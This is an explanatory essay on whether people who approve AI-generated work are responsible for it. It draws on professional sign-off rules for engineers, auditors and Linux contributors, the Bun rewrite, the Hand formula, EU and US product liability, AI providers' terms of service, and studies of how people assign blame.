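Knowing about automation bias probably won't be enough by itself, judging by the doctors who missed most of the faulty drafts in Biro's simulation.

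Article 26 applies to deployers, such as a bank that uses a high-risk scoring system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. A bank that gave one clerk 2,000 refusals a day to approve would have trouble showing that it had supported her, even if it had trained her well.

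These duties are not yet binding. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU's lawmakers adopted it in 2026. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a loan applicant in the EU who suspects that nobody read her application has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

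### One clerk, two kinds of click

In a hypothetical case, a bank clerk in Germany clicks "approve" on 600 AI recommendations in an hour without reading any of them. Half of the recommendations are to offer a loan and half are to refuse one.

If a customer accepts one of the loans, the bank generally can't use its clerk's inattention as a reason to back out. Her click counts much like a signature on a document she didn't read, and the customer may already have relied on the offer by agreeing to buy a car.

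The clerk's inattention makes no difference to the customer with the loan, but it can help an applicant who was refused. If the bank says that an employee made the decision, the applicant can reply that the employee only passed on the software's decision. If a court or regulator agrees, Article 22 applies, and the bank has to show that an exception covers the decision and offer a genuine human review.

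The two results are consistent because the law protects the person outside the bank in each case, by letting the customer rely on the clerk's click and letting the rejected applicant challenge it. The bank bears the consequences of having its clerk approve ten recommendations a minute.

The clerk would probably owe neither of them anything, since the loan contract is with the bank and the GDPR duties are the bank's. She would be more exposed if the bank also had her sign a statement that she had personally reviewed each application. Stephan signed such statements, and although Fannie Mae paid the legal fees, the judge's finding of bad faith was about him.

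## Engineers, auditors and programmers who sign for others' work

An engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge usually hasn't drawn most of them, and the partner who signs a company's audit report has looked at few of the company's invoices. Both professions have rules about what a person must do before signing for work she couldn't check line by line, which makes these signatures different from Jeffrey Stephan's on his foreclosure affidavits. Engineers have to direct the work, and auditors have to test it using methods that another auditor could follow. Programmers who contribute to Linux, the open-source operating system, sign a statement about their right to submit the code, while separate rules cover whether it works.

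### An engineer has to direct the work

In the United States, many engineering plans need the seal of a licensed professional engineer. State laws generally let her seal only work she did herself or others did under her "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics opinion *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process "from conception to completion". She must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing the finished drawings isn't enough if she had no part in the design.

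An engineer who seals plans prepared without her supervision, known as plan stamping, breaks the licensing laws even if the plans are sound. Her state's board can fine her or take away her licence. The rule is strict partly because finished drawings don't show what soil conditions the designer assumed or which alternatives he rejected. The official who receives the plans usually relies on the seal instead of repeating the calculations. If a quick look were enough, some engineers would also sell their seals to anyone.

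In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. A steel fabricator had replaced long hanging rods with pairs of shorter ones, which doubled the load on the connections holding up the higher walkway. The engineering firm approved drawings that showed the change but did not calculate whether the connections could carry the load. Missouri revoked the licences of Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural plans. They argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but a state appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988.

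### The engineer whose designs came from AI

NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced ethics opinion Case 24-02 in September 2025. The case concerns an environmental engineer who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. Her mentor, who used to review her drafts, had retired, so she used AI for both. She checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the designs only a cursory review. Her client found misaligned dimensions in the designs, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

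The society's review board held that the engineer's use of AI to draft the designs was not unethical in itself, but that she was wrong to seal them without having maintained responsible charge. The board was satisfied with how she had checked the report, but criticised her for leaving out technical citations and for giving the client's confidential information to the AI tool without permission. It concluded that she had no duty to tell the client she had used AI unless her contract required it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, which treats AI's contribution as significant enough to warrant disclosure.

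The board had taken a similar approach to older software. In 1990 it let engineers seal drawings made with computer-aided design, provided they had directed the work. In a later case, it objected to an engineer who used a design CD-ROM to sell services in a field where he had no experience. The CD-ROM's marketers had told engineers who had never designed a highway to just click on "Highways". The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors also treats AI software as a tool, and notes that the state's engineering law and rules don't directly ban it.

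Case 24-02 doesn't settle whether a very careful final check could ever be enough for an AI-drafted design, though under the society's definition it couldn't. But the board also compares AI to an intern, whose supervisor sets the constraints, challenges the recommendations and makes sure she understands the result. An engineer could work with AI this way by specifying the flow rates, soil data and safety codes before it drafts anything, then questioning its choices. Asking for "a groundwater treatment system" and checking the result, even for a week, probably wouldn't be enough.

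### An auditor tests a sample

An auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud big enough to influence people who rely on the accounts. International auditing standards describe this as a high level of assurance, but not a guarantee. The auditor works out where errors are likely, tests the company's controls, examines the largest items and samples the rest.

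Suppose a company has 40,000 small invoices and the auditor checks 300 at random. If 1% of the invoices were wrong, she would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors in her sample. So if all 300 are correct, she can be roughly 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of clean checks gives this upper limit. Up to 400 invoices could still be wrong, but errors in such small invoices will barely affect the company's profit. An engineer can't reason this way about the connections in a walkway, because one bad connection can bring it down.

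The auditor also has to record her work in enough detail for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand it. A regulator can then check years later whether she had good grounds for signing. In 2022 a tribunal fined the accounting firm KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had given inspectors false documents about two audits, including meeting minutes they had written after the event.

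Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance in March 2026 on using generative and agentic AI in audits. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator. Large firms were already adopting AI agents for tasks such as analysing financial statements, and Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) names PwC and Deloitte among them.

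The FRC's main concerns are that staff will misuse AI output, that a system's limitations will make its output deficient, and that the work won't meet auditing standards, according to GRC Report's *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*. People remain accountable for the audit. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes the risks and ways to reduce them, with worked examples. The accompanying *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the safeguards into four kinds: designing the system well, certifying it, educating and governing staff, and having people review the output. Together they should give "appropriate confidence in quality of output", and how much of each a firm needs is a matter of professional judgement.

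With this approach, a tired reviewer isn't the only safeguard, because a firm can test a tool on old audits with known answers before anyone relies on it. But a firm that is short of time may decide that a well-tested tool needs very little review, and the factsheet sets no minimum level of review.

A sample can also miss an AI's mistakes if they are concentrated in one place. Suppose an AI reads all 40,000 invoices but misreads every one from a supplier with an unusual layout. If that supplier sent 900 invoices, a random check of 300 should include about seven of them. If it sent only 40, there is roughly a 74% chance that the check will miss them all. The auditor would do better to pick some invoices from every supplier whose layout the tool hasn't seen before.

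### What a Linux sign-off certifies

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but each change must carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. According to the Linux kernel's *Sign your work*, this line certifies that the contributor wrote the change or has the right to pass it on. By adding it, she agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which Linux adopted in 2004 after a company claimed that the kernel contained its code. OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* reproduces the text for an email program that uses the same certificate. The contributor certifies one of these:

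- She created the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the stated open-source licence.
- To the best of her knowledge, it builds on earlier work whose open-source licence lets her submit it with changes.
- Someone else who certified one of these statements gave it to her, and she hasn't changed it.

None of them covers the quality of the code, so a contributor could truthfully certify a change that crashes every computer it runs on. Her certification would be false if she had copied the code from her employer without permission, even if the code were flawless.

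AI-written code doesn't fit the certificate neatly. The third statement requires another person, so it can't apply to code from an AI. The first may apply if the programmer wrote some of the code, or perhaps if she guided the AI closely, but she then has to vouch for her right to submit it without the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge". If the AI reproduced 40 lines from somebody's private program, she would probably have no way to tell.

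Under the Linux kernel's current rule, *AI Coding Assistants*, AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The rule makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code, complying with the licence, adding their own sign-off and "taking full responsibility for the contribution". The certificate itself doesn't require this review.

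The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also sets a rule on quality: "You are expected to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit." A contributor who can't do this should not submit the code. If she submits it anyway, the maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, can reject it without a detailed review. They can also ask her to explain how the code works. This tests whether she read it better than a record that she clicked to approve it, although she might get an AI to draft the explanation too.

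The rule on AI also makes the approver's job easier. An AI preparing a report on a non-trivial bug must first try to write a small program that triggers it. It must then fix the bug, test the fix and list anything it couldn't test. It must never send the report itself. The person who approves the fix can run the same program to check whether the bug is gone.

In September, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the tag, although developers were thought to use AI far more widely. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that it matters whether developers understand their code, whatever tools they used. By early November the page no longer mentioned the tag,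 but it still required contributors to review their changes and sign off on them.

### More code than reviewers can read

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have become part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

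The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The changes had also become longer.

| Share of pull requests | Before the push | By April 2026 |
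|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Most reviewers probably did not read twice as much code as closely as before, though some of those approvals may have been careful.

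The share of changes that the company undid didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This could mean that much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. Because these measures miss undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to maintain, He and colleagues treat the results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may not see the same results.

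### A million new lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner faced the same problem on a larger scale in May 2026, when he merged a change of more than a million lines. He had used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. At 500 lines an hour, reading the whole change would have taken him about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

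Instead, he had at least two other copies of Claude review each piece of code. He gave them the change without the first copy's reasoning and told them to assume the change was wrong. He read a lot of the code himself, comparing it with the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. Before he merged the change, Bun had to pass its existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some systems. He also confirmed that the tests had run.

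The translation still introduced 19 known errors, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated data was inside a check that Rust removes from the release version, so the code worked in the developers' test version but failed for users. A person reading the two versions side by side could easily have missed this. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs.

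Andrew Kelley had a stake in the argument because he created Zig, the language Bun abandoned for Rust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. That is a good objection to relying on tests alone, and the 19 errors support it. But a translation only has to behave like the original, and existing tests are better at checking that than at finding bugs the original already had. Kelley also calls the code "unreviewed", which ignores the AI reviewers and the parts Sumner read.

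Sumner didn't need a professional licence to approve the rewrite, and he had no seal to lose. Bun's open-source licence, like most others, disclaims liability for defects. He mainly risked his reputation and his users' trust.

### What a five-minute check is worth

When nobody can check everything, someone has to decide which checks to skip. American lawyers often approach this question with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). In that case, a barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man who looked after it was away for 21 hours. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible for not keeping someone on board during working hours.

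Most precautions prevent only some accidents, so the value of checking a draft is:

error rate × share of errors the check catches × loss per error

Suppose a five-minute check costs $5 of the approver's time and catches 60% of errors, each of which would cost $5,000.

| Error rate | Errors in 10,000 drafts | Average saving from checking one draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $30 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $3 |
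| 0.01% | 1 | $0.30 |

At a 1% error rate, skipping the check would be negligent under Hand's test, because a $5 check prevents an average loss of $30. At 0.01%, checking all 10,000 drafts would cost $50,000 and save $3,000 on average, so skipping the check looks reasonable. The check pays for itself if at least one draft in 600 is wrong.

The approver may still have to answer for a bad draft, even if only one in 10,000 is bad. If the draft was an order, it probably binds her firm even though she wasn't careless. An engineer who seals a design without having responsible charge of the work breaks the licensing rules, whatever the error rate. A lawyer certifies by signing that she made a reasonable inquiry.

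### When the error rate is a guess

To rely on an error rate of 0.01%, the approver has to know that it is that low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recommends the auditors' rule of thumb, in which the number of error-free drafts needed is three divided by the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If that rate is one in 600, the firm needs about 1,800 drafts without an error, provided the audit catches every error. If the firm uses its five-minute check, which misses 40% of errors, it needs about 3,000 clean results, at a cost of $15,000. It may have to start again when the provider updates the AI.

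*Counting the Bandages* also tested what happens when reviewers underestimate how often drafts are wrong. The reviewers seem to have been AI models, so people might behave differently. When they believed that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes later.

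The 60% is uncertain too. A firm might measure it by planting errors in some drafts, but *Counting the Bandages* warns that this can overstate how well reviewers catch natural ones. The share caught is also likely to fall as errors become rarer. If the check catches only 20% of errors when one draft in 10,000 is wrong, it saves ten cents.

The size of the loss can matter more than either figure. If a design error could cause $100 million of damage, a $5 check that catches 60% of such errors is worth doing even if only one design in 12 million contains one. The calculation also requires putting a price on deaths, which is one reason many people dislike the test. Jury instructions like New Mexico's leave the formula out.

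Hand's test includes losses to everyone, but a firm deciding how much to check may consider only its own. If customers bear $4,500 of each $5,000 loss, a check that saves $30 at a 1% error rate saves the firm $3, and the firm will be tempted to skip it. The firm can't excuse this by showing that its competitors skip the check too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing two barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

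The test also applies separately to each precaution. At an error rate of 0.01%, paying a person $5 to check a draft isn't worthwhile. If a program could do a simpler check for ten cents and catch 40% of the errors, it would save 20 cents per draft. A firm could then be negligent for not running the program, even if it was reasonable to let its staff skip reading the drafts.

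## Whether approval frees the AI's provider and the approver's employer

Suppose a building manager uses an AI assistant to run the heating in a block of flats. One morning it prepares 60 changes, and she approves them all in two minutes. One change, labelled "boiler schedule update", raises the hot water at the taps from 48°C (118°F) to 68°C (154°F), and a tenant burns his arm. He could sue the manager, but he would rather sue her employer or the assistant's provider, because either company can afford to pay. Both companies will be tempted to reply that she approved the change.

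### The employer still answers for her

That reply does little to protect the employer. Approving heating changes is part of the manager's work even when she does it badly, so her employer is vicariously liable for her carelessness.

A company rule telling the manager to read every change probably wouldn't protect her employer either. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, although his employer had expressly forbidden drivers to do this. An English court still held the employer liable, because he was doing the job it paid him to do. The manager's employer would have a better defence if she had used its software to adjust the heating at her sister's house.

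The rule covers employees but generally not independent contractors, so a company that pays freelancers to approve its AI's work may escape vicarious liability. The tenant could still argue that the company was itself careless, for example because it gave one person 60 changes to approve and no time to read them.

### When a later act breaks the chain

The provider doesn't employ the manager, so the tenant has to show that the provider's own carelessness, or a defect in its product, caused his burns. The provider may answer that the manager's approval was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that breaks the causal link between the first wrong and the harm. Courts accept this argument only under certain conditions, mainly that the later act was not reasonably foreseeable.

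In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had dug up a street in New York without putting a proper barrier around the site. A driver who hadn't taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove into the site and hit a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel. The contractor blamed the driver. The state's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor, because a barrier is meant to stop cars from entering, whatever makes a driver lose control.

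A provider that relies on approval to catch its assistant's mistakes is in a similar position. It can easily predict that some people will click without reading, especially when there are 60 changes and a vague label, so skimming shouldn't normally break the chain of causation. The provider has a stronger argument if the manager saw that the water would reach 68°C, knew this could burn someone and approved it anyway.

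If the approval screen warned of scalding in large type and the manager missed it, a jury might find both her and the provider at fault. Most American states let juries divide responsibility by percentage, so a jury can hold her partly responsible without clearing the provider.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

American drug companies have a special version of the provider's argument. The maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who passes on what the patient needs to know. Courts call the doctor a learned intermediary because she knows medicine and the patient, and decides for herself whether to prescribe. Courts also apply this rule to many medical devices.

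The rule protects a company only if its warning to the doctor was adequate, and it doesn't excuse a contaminated batch. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court also held that a company couldn't rely on the rule alone after advertising a contraceptive directly to patients.

A doctor who approves an AI's reading of a scan fits the rule fairly well if she has the scan and the training to disagree, but the building manager doesn't, because she has no special knowledge of how the assistant sets temperatures. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is also much vaguer than a drug label, which lists particular risks. If a provider knows that its software often misreads handwritten doses, an adequate warning would have to include that risk.

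The rule can produce a strange result when the doctor doesn't read the warning. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow claimed that Pfizer had not adequately warned about the suicide risk of its antidepressant Zoloft. Her husband's doctor testified that he hadn't read the label before prescribing the drug. A federal appeals court ruled for Pfizer, because a stronger warning would have made no difference to a doctor who didn't read it.

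If courts treated AI warnings the same way, an approver's admission that they click through everything could greatly help the provider's defense. The injured person would do better to challenge the design. The tenant, for example, could argue that the assistant should never have been able to set the water to a scalding temperature with one click, whatever the warning said.

### The EU's new product liability rules

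European law will soon be clearer about liability when a product defect and a person's mistake combine to cause harm. The new rules, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), apply to products put on the market after December 8, 2026. The EU corrected that date in May from December 9. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial enough update can turn existing software into a new product.

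The directive treats software as a product, even if customers use it over the internet, and treats an AI system's developer as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, or as the law requires.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when "an act or omission of a third party" also contributed to the damage. The tenant approved nothing, so in his claim the manager is a third party. If the assistant was defective, the provider would owe him full compensation even though she hadn't read the change. The provider might then recover part of this from her employer under national law. The example in the directive's explanatory recitals is a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the wording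 also covers a careless approver.

A court could reduce the provider's liability, or rule it out, if the injured person was at fault, for example if the manager had burned her own hand after approving the change without reading it. The same applies if someone for whom the injured person is responsible was at fault.

The directive covers only some losses, and only people can claim, not companies:

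| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A tenant's burns | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A family's ruined carpet | Yes |
| Deleted family photos with no free way to restore them | Yes |
| A self-employed accountant's deleted client files | No, because she used them for work |
| Machinery used only for business | No |
| $50,000 of unwanted toner | No, because the loss is purely financial and the buyer is a company |
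| An overpriced hotel suite | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The directive therefore does not cover most mistakes that people approve in orders and payments. Someone who loses money may still have a claim under national contract or negligence law.

The provider's best argument is probably that its assistant wasn't defective, because a person had to approve each change. But under the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer has to expect some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Approving the sixtieth change of the morning without reading it looks like a similar lapse. Even so, one bad setting in a million might not make an assistant defective, particularly if it showed the new temperature in red and asked the manager to type it in.

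A provider might also argue that its assistant only supplied information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider would cite this case, and the user would reply that the chatbot is software, which the directive does count as a product. The provider's argument would be much weaker if the assistant had changed a boiler's settings, because it would have done more than supply information.

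Proving a defect in an AI system is difficult, so the directive makes it easier for the injured person. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. If the provider fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, which could include parts of the AI Act. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI works.

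The approver's employer is usually not a manufacturer. It can become one by selling the assistant under its own name, or by modifying it substantially and then putting it to use.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The directive would have done little for people harmed by an approved action, because its recitals excluded cases in which an AI only gave advice and a person then assessed that advice and acted.

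### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (2026), added by the bill AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, may be narrower than it sounds. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that it knew of no defendant who had ever won with this argument. Technology companies and the state's chamber of commerce worried that the bill would keep out useful evidence about causation. The final law lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

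When someone approved the action, a provider would want those defences anyway. It can say that the manager approved the change, so it doesn't need to say that the AI acted alone. The ban also applies to people who use AI, so the manager and her employer can't blame the assistant's autonomy, though they can still argue that the provider built the assistant badly.

Suppose a jury awards the tenant $100,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $200,000 for pain, and finds the provider 30% responsible and the manager 70%. In California, he can collect the whole $100,000 from the provider, but only 30% of the $200,000, or $60,000. If the manager's employer is bankrupt and uninsured, he may never collect the other $140,000. Under the EU directive, the manager's share of the blame wouldn't reduce what the provider owes him, though whether he can claim for pain at all depends on national law.

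Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry in *Operational Agency* that AI's independence will shield the companies behind it while liability falls on the nearest person, whatever control she had. AB 316 addresses the first problem when a company blames the AI. Whether liability falls on the nearest person depends on how juries divide fault, and an approver is an obvious person for them to consider first because her name is in the log.

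### A chatbot with nobody in between

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline then refused to grant the reduction.

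In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

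In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an approver would have made little difference to the customer. If an airline employee had approved the chatbot's answer before Moffatt saw it, Air Canada would still have been liable, but it could also have disciplined the employee. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The decision also leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on some but never produced them.

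### Terms that make the user check

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its dots responsible for what the dots do, including purchases, and for "reviewing actions and communications". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all of Claude's actions and tell them not to rely on any action without independently confirming that it is accurate. OpenAI's *Business terms* make business customers "solely responsible" for evaluating its output.

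The terms also limit what users can recover. In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, the limit is what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is more. Anthropic counts payments over six months. If the traveller with the $1,800 hotel suite paid $20 a month for the service, they could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer* reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four shift the risk of relying on the AI to the user.

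American courts often enforce such limits when a customer has only lost money, but in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's highest court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. Courts are less willing to enforce limits when someone gets hurt. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a new car's steering failed and the buyer's wife was injured. New Jersey's highest court refused to let the manufacturer rely on a standard warranty that promised only to replace faulty parts.

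The assistant's terms can't limit the tenant's claim, because he never agreed to them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that contracts between businesses and AI vendors don't bind consumers or regulators. It also describes a case in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers. The court accepted that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent, so an employer's part in the hiring doesn't necessarily free the vendor.

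But a provider that loses a lawsuit to an outsider may try to recover the money from its customer. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover its losses from claims connected with their use of the service, while OpenAI's require this only of businesses. If a court enforced such a clause against the manager's employer, the employer would have to reimburse the provider for what it paid the tenant.

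European consumers have more protection. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI still tells users to check its output, but it applies its fixed liability limit only to business use and promises to provide its services with reasonable skill and care. The new EU directive goes further for the injuries it covers by barring any contract from limiting what a manufacturer owes the injured person.

Even where a limit fails, the user's duty to check may matter as evidence. A jury might think less of a user who promised to review every action and then reviewed none. Her lawyer could respond that the provider advertised the assistant as a way to save time, which it won't do if she has to confirm everything independently.

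### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

Many economists and lawyers would put the loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost, to give that person or company a reason to prevent the next error. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

The best argument for holding providers liable is that one repair protects every user. Suppose an assistant confuses boxes with single units in one order in 10,000, and each mistake costs $2,000. If its users approve 50 million orders a year, they lose $10 million. The provider could spend $500,000 on a program that compares units with the supplier's catalogue and catches 80% of these mistakes, saving $8 million. If users instead spent 50 cents' worth of time checking each order, the checks would cost $25 million, more than the mistakes themselves. The provider can also spot an error that recurs among thousands of customers,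 each of whom may see it only once.

Other errors depend on facts that only the approver knows. An assistant might sensibly order 1,000 toner cartridges because the office used that many last year, but the office manager knows that half the staff are moving out next month. She can catch the error in five seconds if the screen shows the quantity. The provider could catch it only by asking every customer about their plans. If the provider had to refund every approved mistake, some users would stop reading what they approve, and careful customers would pay higher fees to cover the careless ones' mistakes.

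I don't expect either argument to win for every kind of error. The provider's control over the screen also complicates the second, because the office manager's knowledge doesn't help if the screen shows only "Toner reorder, usual supplier".

 

A sensible division would make approvers responsible for mistakes that were obvious on the screen and depended on their own knowledge, and providers responsible for mistakes that the screen hid or that recur across many users. It would also cover mistakes that a person approved. It is unclear whether the New York enforcement attorney's proposal covers these.

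Scholars disagree about how much the law has to change to reach results like these. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues from an economic analysis that AI is mostly like other products, and that existing law needs adjusting rather than replacing. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, for example. He suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the United States this would help injured people, because they can usually win such a case without showing that the maker should have chosen a safer design.

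Mukherjee and Chang think AI's independence strains the existing rules much more. They would have courts examine an AI's goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then set out how developers, deployers and users each contributed. This would help in the tenant's case because the court would consider the vague label and the missing temperature limit as well as the manager's click.

It should also include her workload. The provider can improve the label and the manager can read more carefully, but her employer decides how many changes she has to approve. If the employer has to pay for the tenant's burns, it has a good reason to let the assistant handle the 50 harmless changes alone and give the manager time to read the ten that could hurt someone.

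## Whether an approver deserves the blame

A court can order the building manager's employer to pay for the tenant's burns without deciding whether the manager deserves blame for them. Psychologists have studied whom people blame when a person and an AI get something wrong together. Approvers have good reason to care about the results, since their bosses and colleagues will probably judge them much as the participants did. But the experiments can't show who deserves blame, because most people might judge such cases unfairly.

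### Whom people hold responsible

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank, either two employees or an employee and an AI, that had made a mistake with customers' loans. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100. The table shows the share they gave to one human member, who in some versions was the participant.

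| Who was judged, and for what | Share when paired with a colleague | Share when paired with an AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| Another employee, for falsified financial information | 51.4 | about 65 | 0.71 |
| Another employee, for a filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| The participant, for loans too big to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
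| Another employee, for discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| The participant, for discriminatory lending (repeat) | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

The effect size is each gap divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The human got a larger share in every comparison when the partner was an AI. This held even when participants judged themselves and could have blamed the machine, although they were easier on themselves than on other employees. Nyilasy and colleagues think the main reason is that people see an AI as less free to make its own decisions. In the second study, this perception accounted for about 5 of the 12 points that having an AI partner added to the human's share. Whether the AI seemed to have a mind made no clear difference.

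The paper treats an even split as the right answer because nobody knew who had caused the mistake. This assumes that an AI can carry half of the moral responsibility, which most philosophers would deny. If the philosophers are right, participants had good reason to give the AI less than half. If participants made a mistake, it was to assign the rest to an employee instead of to the bank or the AI's maker, but the slider didn't offer those choices. All the studies were about imaginary bank loans, and none tested a person who approves an AI's work.

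In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI deleted a business's data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

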